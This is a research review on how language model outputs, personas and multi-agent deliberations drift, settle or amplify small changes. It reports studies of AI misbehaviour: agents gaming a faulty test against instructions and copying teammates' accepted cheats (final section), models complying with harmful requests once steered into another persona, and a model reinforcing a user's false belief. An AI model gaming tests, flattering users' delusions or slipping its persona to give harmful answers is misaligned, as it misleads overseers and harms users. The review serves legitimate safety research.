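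### Loops that settle into a pattern

An attractor is a set of states that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The clearest candidates for attractors in language models come from loops in which a model repeatedly processes its own output.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Instead of wandering through the many possible wordings, the texts tended to alternate between two. GPT-4o-mini, for example, switched between "safeguard" and "protection" in a sentence about the US Senate. The researchers measured this with

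τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle has τ = 1. For six of the models on English sentences, τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. An ordinary single paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68 in a related test, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.32. A text that hardly changed at all would also score close to 1, but the researchers compared every pair of rounds and found that odd rounds resembled each other, as did even ones.

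The pattern persisted when the researchers switched models or instructions between rounds. They also edited 5% of the text after each round, which is close to a repeated small perturbation. Synonym replacement lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66 and word swaps to 0.62. So the loop withstood changes of vocabulary better than changes of structure. This is better evidence of a restoring force than a negative regression slope would be, because the researchers disturbed the system.

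τ compares a run only with itself, so it doesn't show whether the edited and unedited runs ended in the same cycle. The program also favoured repetition by keeping the most probable of the ten candidates it generated at each round. The cycles weakened when it chose a candidate at random instead.

When a model repeatedly processes its own output in a loop, whether the text settles depends on the instruction. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-round loops with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both starting from the same sentence about music. The first loop's instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning. Each sentence stayed close to the one before (a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 is identical), and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. The second loop's instruction was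 to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea. Similarity between successive sentences then varied mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, defining exploratory as unbounded or aperiodic movement. The second loop's movement can't literally be unbounded, because the method represents every sentence as a vector of length 1. It might not be aperiodic either, because the program that searched for stable clusters required successive sentences to be similar and would have missed a regular alternation between a claim and its opposite. The experiment also used only one starting sentence, so it can't show whether nearby starting points merge, which is what contraction means in dynamical systems theory.

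The first loop is compatible with the two-step cycles of Wang and colleagues. If a sentence alternates between two synonyms, a measure based on meaning shows almost no change, while edit distance detects the alternation.

### Models in conversation with themselves

A conversation can settle into an attractor far from where it began. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbolic exchanges with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" state. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If so, drift grows as these small biases compound, then settles when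 the conversation reaches a state that persists.

Ko and Geiping looked for such states in debates of 20 turns on 20 topics, including the death penalty and school uniforms. Two copies of a model took opposite sides. The researchers turned each reply into a vector, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the different models ended up. Their main evidence for separate endpoint regions, or basins, is a score that exceeds 1 for every model:

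basin score of A = (average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of its nearest rival) / W

W is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre. The numerator always equals W plus the average squared distance of the other model's endpoints from A's centre. The score is therefore at least 1, and it would exceed 1 for almost any data, including two models with identical sets of endpoints, which would score 2.

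Only the other statistics can support the claim, and they are mixed. In the table, the variance ratio exceeds 1 when the centres of the different models are further apart than the endpoints of the model in question. The last column compares how much a model's replies vary across topics at the end of a conversation and at the start.

| Model | Basin score | Variance ratio | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first |
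|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 4.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 2.14 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 2.06 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.79 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.77 | 1.31 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns) | 1.84 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

Three models meet both expectations for an attractor, because their endpoints differ from those of other models and are closer together than their starting points. The other five spread out as the debate went on. Four of those five have a basin score below 2, which means that the nearest other model's endpoints are closer, on average, to the model's centre than its own endpoints are.

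Grouping the endpoints by model gave a silhouette score of only 0.066, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean better-separated groups. This is higher than chance would produce, but it indicates heavy overlap. Grouping by topic gave −0.032, which is not very informative because subtracting the topic averages had already removed most of the differences between topics.

Repeating selected debates with three random seeds led to similar regions, as did removing the assigned sides. The models therefore seem to have characteristic ways of ending a debate. It is less certain whether they had stopped drifting by turn 20, because these statistics use only the first and last turns.

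The content of the debates changed more clearly than the vectors did. Across all the conversations, including those between different models, agreement as rated by a language model (on a scale from −1 to 1) rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. The share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%, even though most of the debaters were told to take opposite sides.

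## How stable a model's persona is over a conversation

A conversation can change a model's persona as well as its answers. Training gives chat models a default persona, the helpful assistant, and a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) can assign another, such as a tutor or a vampire. Persona changes matter for safety because a model that refuses a harmful request as an assistant may comply in another persona.

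Researchers measure a model's persona by giving it personality questionnaires, repeating probe questions during a conversation, or reading its internal activations. All of these methods are noisy, so they can only detect drift that is larger than the noise.

### How wording and order change questionnaire scores

In a typical personality questionnaire, the respondent rates statements such as "I worry about things" on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings gives a score for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

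Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to open models in 250 different question orders at temperature zero. They asked the questions one by one in a single conversation, so changing the order also changed what the model had already said. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations over 0.3 points. For comparison, a model that answers a question with 4 in 90% of orders and 5 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages about nine questions, so if each answer varied that much independently, the score's standard deviation would be only about 0.1.

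Paraphrasing the questions increased this spread in the four models above 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in the 19 smaller ones. Reasoning before answering also increased the spread, but that comparison used a temperature of 0.6, so it mixes the effect of question order with ordinary sampling variation.

Other tests also show that question order matters for some models. *CAPE* (2025) found stable profiles for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo but large shifts for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, especially when all the questions on one trait were grouped together. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) used a survey of media use rather than personality. Gemini answered it as 1,141 simulated Koreans, three times in the standard order to provide a rerun baseline and once in a shuffled order. Shuffling raised the averages on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30.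 *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, cites work in which numbering the answer options instead of lettering them, or reversing the scale, also produced a different trait profile.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, raise a more basic problem, which is that a score may reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers. They model an answer x as

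x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the middle of the scale, θ the trait and b the response bias. The sign k is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones, such as "I keep my cool" in a test of neuroticism. If F and R are the average answers to ordinary and reversed statements, then

θ = m + ½(F − R) and b = ½(F + R) − m

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire without reversed statements would give it a trait score of 4. Five of the 56 models tested gave the same answer to every statement. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Bias was smaller in the commercial models but didn't disappear. The high share doesn't show that models have no stable character, because it would also be high if all the models had nearly the same personality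 and little except bias varied.

*PTCBENCH* (2026) found that trait scores hardly varied over five repeated tests in neutral conditions but shifted when the researchers described a particular location or event. The repeated tests alone can't show whether a trait or a bias stayed constant, because a steady bias also produces steady scores.

Questionnaires can also miss drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played personas of different intensity, and their self-ratings changed by an average of at most 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed an intense persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

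Agreement between separate runs doesn't rule out drift either, because all the runs can drift in the same direction. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) simulated each patient 50 times. For five of six models, the standard deviation of the questionnaire scores was only 2% to 4% of their mean. But over nine neutral exchanges, the scores rose in four of the five models tested.

### Changing the prompt that assigns the persona

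*Stable Personas* also compared different versions of the persona prompt. For intense personas, observer ratings fell by 4.0 points with the original text and 3.7 with a paraphrase. For moderate personas, the ratings fell by 2.7 and 3.3 points respectively. Rewording therefore had no consistent effect on how fast the persona faded.

de Souza Melo (2026), in *Prompt Volatility*, makes a stronger claim, that the initial prompt plays a critical role in long-term stability. The study gave one GPT-4-class model either a detailed prompt for the role of technical analyst or a looser one. It then sent messages that tried to override the role, distract the model or contradict its instructions. A program looked for signs of the role in each reply. The detailed prompt scored 2.0, the maximum, in every run, and the looser one averaged 1.43.

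This study is weak evidence about drift because every message started from a fresh context, so nothing could build up. The two prompts also differed in content, so the study didn't test rewording. The detailed prompt may have supplied more of the words that the program counted. At most, the result suggests that an explicit role helps a model resist a single attack.

### Repeating a probe question

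Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave two copies of a model different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a probe question and had a program score the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The original conversation continued without the probe.

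In a set of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Li and colleagues suggest that the system prompt loses influence because the model attends to it less. In one part of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped at each new turn and stayed nearly level within a turn.

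They tested this idea by raising the share π to πᵏ, with k below 1. If k is 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The change reduced drift but also lowered accuracy on MMLU somewhat. Repeating the system prompt worked better late in the conversation. Both results are consistent with the attention explanation but don't prove it.

A program can recognise French, but a character's values are harder to score. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, therefore compare answers by their embeddings. They ask a simulated client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, both before the conversation and at later turns. If A₀ and Aₜ are the answers to one question at the start and at turn t, and E is the embedding model, then

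drift at turn t = 1 − cos( E(A₀), E(Aₜ) )

The distance between the two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and can be at most 2. It can grow without any change of character, because an answer may pick up the topic of the conversation. For example, a client who has spent ten turns discussing a budget may mention money when asked about values.

Luo and Laban used the measure to compare two ways of presenting the conversation to each model. The ordinary way uses fixed speaker labels, while theirs relabels every message as coming from the model itself or from its partner. Across GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, relabelling reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and question. The topic affects both versions, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

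Relabelling had a much larger effect on echoing, in which one speaker takes over the other's role. With ordinary labels, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. In one conversation, a client who had asked for financial advice began giving it. After relabelling, the annotators found no echoing.

Confusion about who said what seems to have contributed a lot to echoing, which disappeared after the relabelling even though the two models still read each other's messages. One of Luo and Laban's hypotheses is that echoing grows through feedback, as each model copies the other's small departures from its role, but this result shows that feedback alone is not enough to cause it.

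### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure the persona inside the model. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts per role. It also answered them as itself. A judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations in the middle of the model over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The axis is the difference

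v = average activation as the Assistant − average activation over the fully played roles

The position of a reply is the dot product of its average activation with v. A high value means the model is close to its usual Assistant state. The choice of v wasn't arbitrary, because it nearly coincides with the direction along which the roles differ most. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona, and pushing them away made the models more likely to claim a human life story or a mystical identity.

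Lu and colleagues studied drift by having another model play the user in four domains, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant position when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three tested models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

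### Whether the user or the model drives the drift

Lu and colleagues turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings and used linear regression to predict the position of the reply to each one. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in how much the position changed from the previous reply.

Two simple rules help interpret this. Let dₜ be the model's distance from its usual Assistant position at turn t, and let uₜ be the pull of the user's latest message.

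- Driven: dₜ = c·uₜ + noise
- Self-amplifying: dₜ = a·dₜ₋₁ + noise, with a above 1

Under the driven rule, a question about consciousness moves the model away from its usual persona, and a question about code brings it back. Under the self-amplifying rule, an early shift keeps growing whatever the user writes, so the latest message is a poor predictor of the model's position. The latest message predicts position with a high R², which favours the driven rule.

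The low R² for the change in position is compatible with the driven rule. Under that rule, the change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one, and neighbouring messages in a conversation tend to be alike. If the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position, and the pulls of successive messages have a correlation of 0.55, the rule gives an R² of about 0.10 for the change.

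The evidence is still indirect. A message that accuses the model of hedging also contains information about its earlier replies, so it may predict the model's position partly because it reflects the previous position. Regressing the model's position on both the latest message and the previous position would be a better test.

Even if the model only follows the user, the conversation can amplify drift when the user reacts to the model. Suppose the model's displacement is 0.8 times the pull of the user's message, and the pull of the user's next message is 1.5 times that displacement. Every exchange then multiplies the displacement by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and after 14 exchanges it is about 13 times as large. If the user's pull only equals the displacement, the displacement shrinks to 4% of its original size over the same 14 exchanges. The growth rate depends on both the model and the user, so testing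 the model with fixed messages can't measure it. Two models in conversation also react to each other, which may help to produce the model-specific end states that Ko and Geiping looked for.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies resembles such a loop. The user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher, Qwen hedged less, and the user became more convinced. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was encouraging the belief.

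In another case, a prompt told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant position. A series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. Lu and colleagues describe this as an "Assistant attractor". But the user's questions moved the model back, so the case fits the driven rule at least as well as it fits an attractor.

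### Harmful answers, and limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each one with 440 harmful requests, one per conversation. The position in the first turn correlated with the share of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation.

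Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but distance from that end didn't by itself determine how harmful the answers were. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. These positions also came from assigned roles, so the correlation doesn't directly measure the harm that follows from gradual drift.

The researchers also set a lower limit for the position, a method they call activation capping. If h is an activation, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the limit, the rule is

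h → h − v · min( h·v − τ, 0 )

With τ = 5, the rule moves an activation at position 3 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. It was applied in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Across 1,100 malicious persona prompts, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall.

The true drop in performance may be somewhat larger, since Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same tests. The limit was also close to the average position of ordinary Assistant replies, so it alters many normal answers as well as extreme ones. None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play, where the user may want the model to leave the Assistant persona. The method needs access to the model's activations, and they haven't tried it on frontier models or with reasoning switched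 on.

### Assigned characters over a hundred rounds

Models that start in an assigned role can drift the other way, towards their default behaviour. In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The user's messages came from a fixed list of either interview questions for the character or practical requests, such as asking for a recipe. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions there. The table shows the trends for the models with a persona.

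| Measure | Interviews with the character | Practical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the persona | Falls | Falls further |
| Quality on general instructions | Rises towards the level without a persona | Rises, then falls |
| Following exact constraints | No clear trend | Declines |
| Refusing harmful requests | Rises | Rises |
| Refusing harmless requests | Rises | No clear rise |

At the start, models with a persona answered harmful requests more often than the same models without one. The gap narrowed as the persona faded. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers fell by 41% between the first and last rounds. Larger models kept their personas better but still drifted.

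This drift towards the default is the reverse of what Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations, but the user's messages could drive both. Practical requests pull a model towards the Assistant wherever it starts, and emotional or philosophical messages pull it away. The type of message can't be the whole explanation, because personas also faded when every question was about the character. The growing context may dilute the original instruction, as Li and colleagues proposed. The user's reactions to the model's replies can't be the cause here, because the questions were fixed in advance.

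### Long coding sessions and real users

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found more persona drift in coding than Lu and colleagues did. They copied the context of real programming sessions at several points and asked each copy questions such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant style. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

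The difference was often present at the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the difference didn't depend on the history of a particular session. A short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested, but control exchanges suggest that almost any interruption might help.

Lu and colleagues measured activations during replies that helped with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask models about themselves. The drift could also be mild, as when a model named Python as a favourite instead of denying that it had preferences. But the coding history also made some models write longer answers and break simple formatting rules in ordinary chat.

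Most of this evidence comes from simulated users or scripted questions. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with older adults and found that the assistant drifted from its role in 455 of 4,338 turns. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of turns with drift rose from 3% in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through.

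Those 455 turns formed 214 separate episodes, so an average episode lasted about two turns. Some episodes probably ended because the session did, but the assistant often returned to its role, which would be unlikely if drift kept amplifying itself. The peak late in the session may be partly due to what the assistant was doing at that stage, not just the length of the conversation.

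## How groups of models amplify a small change

In a group, one model's reply becomes part of the next model's prompt. If a reworded request leads one model to give an unusual reply, the others may outweigh that reply or build on it.

### Averaging and tipping

Suppose five agents each rate a proposal from 0 to 1, and a rewording raises one agent's rating by 0.1. The group's mean rises by 0.02, and if every agent then adopts the mean, the difference stays at 0.02. But suppose the agents instead follow the majority, and three of them start below 0.5 and two above. The same rewording can then move one of the three above 0.5, which flips the majority, and all five agents follow the new majority in the next round.

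Whether a shift fades or grows depends on how strongly the agents react to each other. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured how far an agent's score on a human value, such as self-discipline, moves when the average score of the replies it reads moves by one point. Averaged over 56 values, this factor ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If the same factor applied in every round, less than 1% of a shift would remain after five rounds with Llama and about 8% with Gemma. A factor above 1 would make the shift grow. The factor also varied widely between values. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.98 for one value, and a shift planted in that value persisted from round to round.

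Groups of models often reach agreement. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin for 80 rounds. Disagreement within the group fell roughly exponentially, and the final opinion depended more on the topic than on the agents' initial opinions. Some groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin ended up against it. A pull towards one opinion, like the attractors that Ko and Geiping looked for in debates between two models, should also make two slightly different runs converge.

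Amplification is about how much runs differ from each other, and agreement within a group doesn't guarantee agreement between runs. A committee could be unanimous in every run and still choose a different option each time.

Drift can also occur without amplification. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models of up to 9 billion parameters revise their beliefs after input from a peer. Each exchange added a small bias, and in simulations of large populations, four of the models ended up confident in false claims. But if two runs start with beliefs of 0.30 and 0.31 and every exchange adds 0.01 to both, they stay 0.01 apart until they reach the maximum, where the difference disappears.

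A group of models may tip suddenly into a collective bias. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts that this happens once the members' conformity passes a critical level. *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interaction can magnify or overturn individual preferences, depending on the number of agents. Tests of a single agent therefore can't show how a group will behave.

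### Five agents over twenty rounds

In *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) measured the distance between runs directly. Committees of five agents discussed 12 policy scenarios, on subjects such as immigration, health care and climate, for 20 rounds. At each turn, an agent gave a short argument and divided a total of 1 among three options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agents voted after the last round.

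The researchers aimed to run each committee 20 times with an identical prompt at temperature zero. The models ran on commercial services, where rounding and batching can change the output even at that setting. In a check with GPT-4.1-mini, repeated calls gave different text or preferences in about 40% to 50% of trials.

If p̄ᵢ(t) is the committee's average preference in run i at round t, and R is the number of runs, the divergence is the average distance over all pairs of runs:

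D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖, over all pairs i < j

The empirical Lyapunov exponent is the slope λ of a line fitted to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. The distance D(t) doubles every ln 2 / λ rounds. The table shows the results for a health insurance scenario as doubling times. "Uniform" committees used only GPT-4.1-mini, while "mixed" ones combined five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

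| Committee | Slope per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5-fold |
| Uniform, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5-fold |
| Mixed, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4-fold |

The first committee's divergence grew too slowly to double before the experiment ended. Even the third committee's grew only fast enough to double slightly more than twice.

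### Roles, mixed models and the chair

Four of the agents were each given a different concern (welfare, rights, equity or security), and the fifth was a chair that had to summarise the discussion and move it towards a consensus. In the health scenario, the committee with roles had more than twice the slope of the uniform committee. But across all 12 scenarios at temperature zero, roles raised the slope in six and lowered it in six. The average slope rose from 0.025 to 0.037, and more than half of that increase came from one immigration scenario.

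Mixing models raised the slope in the health scenario, but the increase may be due more to the models used than to mixing them. In the immigration scenario, committees made up of only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok-3 had slopes of 0.031 to 0.069 without roles, compared with 0.0045 for GPT-4.1-mini. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with one of these more variable models would therefore probably raise the slope even without mixing. Combining roles with mixed models gave a lower slope than mixing alone, so the effects of roles and mixing don't add up.

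The chair had the clearest effect. In the immigration scenario, it changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while every other role did so less than once. Removing the chair's instructions but keeping the agent reduced the slope from 0.084 to 0.030. Without those instructions, the committee took a median of 16 rounds to form a majority instead of two, but every run reached the same decision. The chair is a plausible channel for feedback because it summarises the discussion and passes the summary back to the group. Shimao and colleagues removed the chair's instructions in five scenarios, and the slope fell in all of them, although only two of the reductions were clearly different from zero.

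Shorter memory also reduced divergence. The agents normally saw the last 15 arguments, or three full rounds. Cutting this to three lowered the slope in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one did so in both scenarios tested. Both results fit the idea that old differences re-enter the discussion through the transcript. The study didn't measure whether the decisions got better or worse.

A slope doesn't show how often the decision changes. These results all come from the immigration scenario with GPT-4.1-mini.

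| Committee | Slope | Runs that departed from the most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0.0045 | 0% |
| Roles | 0.0838 | 45% |
| Roles, at temperature 0.0001 | 0.0400 | 40% |
| Roles, without equity instructions | 0.0413 | 25% |
| Roles, without chair instructions | 0.0304 | 0% |
| Roles, six different wordings | 0.0300 | 33% |

The last two rows have nearly the same slope but very different decisions. The second and third rows also show how imprecise the slope is, since a temperature of 0.0001 should behave almost exactly like zero.

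### Rewording the scenario

For the last row, the researchers wrote the immigration scenario in six ways, including bureaucratic, conversational and legal styles. GPT-4o rated every pair of versions at least 8.5 out of 10 for similarity in meaning. They ran each version once, and four committees chose option A while two chose option B.

Shimao and colleagues take this split as a sign that wording affects the decision, though they call the evidence directional. The rerun baseline explains the split just as well. If each run has a 55% chance of reaching the most common decision, six runs of the same text would all agree less than 4% of the time. A slope also doesn't measure the initial distance, so the lower slope doesn't support the paper's suggestion that rewording is a smaller disturbance than rounding.

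### Whether the growth is chaotic

Exponential growth in the distance between runs would be a sign of chaos, but these measurements can't establish that the growth is exponential. Two sets of preferences can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and the average distance over all pairs of 20 runs can't exceed about 0.99. An average distance that starts at 0.1 and doubles every seven rounds would reach that limit after about 24 rounds.

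It is also hard to distinguish exponential growth from slower kinds with only eighteen rounds of data. If the distance grows from 0.10 to 0.25, it reaches 0.158 halfway through the rounds if the growth is exponential and 0.175 if it is linear. That difference would be hard to detect with twenty noisy runs.

A random walk could produce a similar slope. If every run started at the same point and took an independent random step in each round, the distance between runs would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, even though nothing amplifies the differences. A line fitted to ln D(t) over rounds 3 to 20 would then have a slope of 0.051, close to the 0.0541 and 0.0519 that the committees with roles produced. If the distance instead grew in proportion to the number of rounds, the slope would be 0.102, higher than any in the health scenario.

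Random steps could realistically explain the growing distance between runs, because the services add new noise at every call. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, in its model of debate, an agent's expected belief stays the same from one round to the next if its neighbours' average belief equals its own. Separate runs of such a process can still move apart. In the committee study, the slope was far higher with the rounds in their real order than with the order shuffled. This shows that the distance increases over time, which also happens in a random walk.

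The formula also averages the distances before taking the logarithm, so a few pairs can dominate the result. If ten pairs start 0.1 apart and one of them grows to 1.1, the average doubles even though the other nine haven't changed.

Most of the growth of a rounding error in the committee must happen when the error first changes a token, after which the discussion may add a further factor of about four. At a slope of 0.084 per round, a difference of one millionth would take about 137 rounds to reach 0.1. This is too slow to support the description Shimao and colleagues give in the supplement, where they call the committee a "chaos amplifier" that expands tiny rounding differences into large ones. In the main text, they describe their exponent more cautiously as an instability index, and they don't claim that all such committees are chaotic.

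### One changed token in a repeatable committee

Two of the same researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), later removed the constant noise in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They ran five Qwen2.5-7B agents on a health-financing scenario in a set-up that reproduced every token exactly. They then disturbed one hidden vector while the model was generating a single token, and let the discussion continue without further interference.

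The disturbance changed the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials at tokens with a small logit margin, and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a large margin. Some disturbances were as large as the hidden vector, but the difference remained after excluding the two largest sizes (142 of 3,840 trials against none of 1,920).

The researchers followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the discussion. The wording continued to differ in all 15, the preferences or the decision changed in four, and the final decision changed in three. A single changed token can therefore reverse a committee's decision, although the decision stayed the same in the other 12 cases. The 15 cases were specially selected, so they don't show how often this happens. The study also had no single-agent comparison, so it can't show that the group amplified the change.

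### Two models compared with one

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, using a repeated game. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do fairly well if they cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator does better still. The researchers described the same strategic persona either plainly or more descriptively. Each model played against four fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, and against a copy of itself.

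The change of style shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against the fixed strategies. When two copies played each other, cooperation fell from 98% to 23%, a shift of 75 points. Interaction also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 29), but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Each condition had 30 runs, so variation between runs can't explain the large differences.

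This is better evidence of amplification than the committee slopes, because it measures the same change with and without a partner that can react. But when two copies played each other, both had the altered description, so part of the larger effect may come from changing two players instead of one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A difference between runs becomes a safety failure when one group follows a rule and the other breaks it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six commercial models, mostly GPT-5.6-Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

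When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
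|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so spreading isn't inevitable.

Correction after the fact helped only partly. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

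Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share doubled about every two rounds, though this measures the number of cheaters and not a distance between runs. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, which suggests that cheating spread between neighbours.

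Every network contained a planted cheater, so there is no baseline for how much cheating would have appeared without one. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. On a second problem, none of the other agents cheated, despite the planted cheater.

### How a planted cheat differs from a rewording

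A planted cheat gives the other agents a working method, and an "accepted" label suggests that the method is allowed, so every agent is pushed toward cheating. A neutral rewording gives agents no such information and could make cheating either more or less likely. The measures also differ, since *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which studies planted errors, counts how many agents adopt the error rather than measuring how far apart two runs are.

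The closest thing to a prompt change in Vaid is a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. But the sentence isn't neutral, because it tells the agent how the system grades its work.

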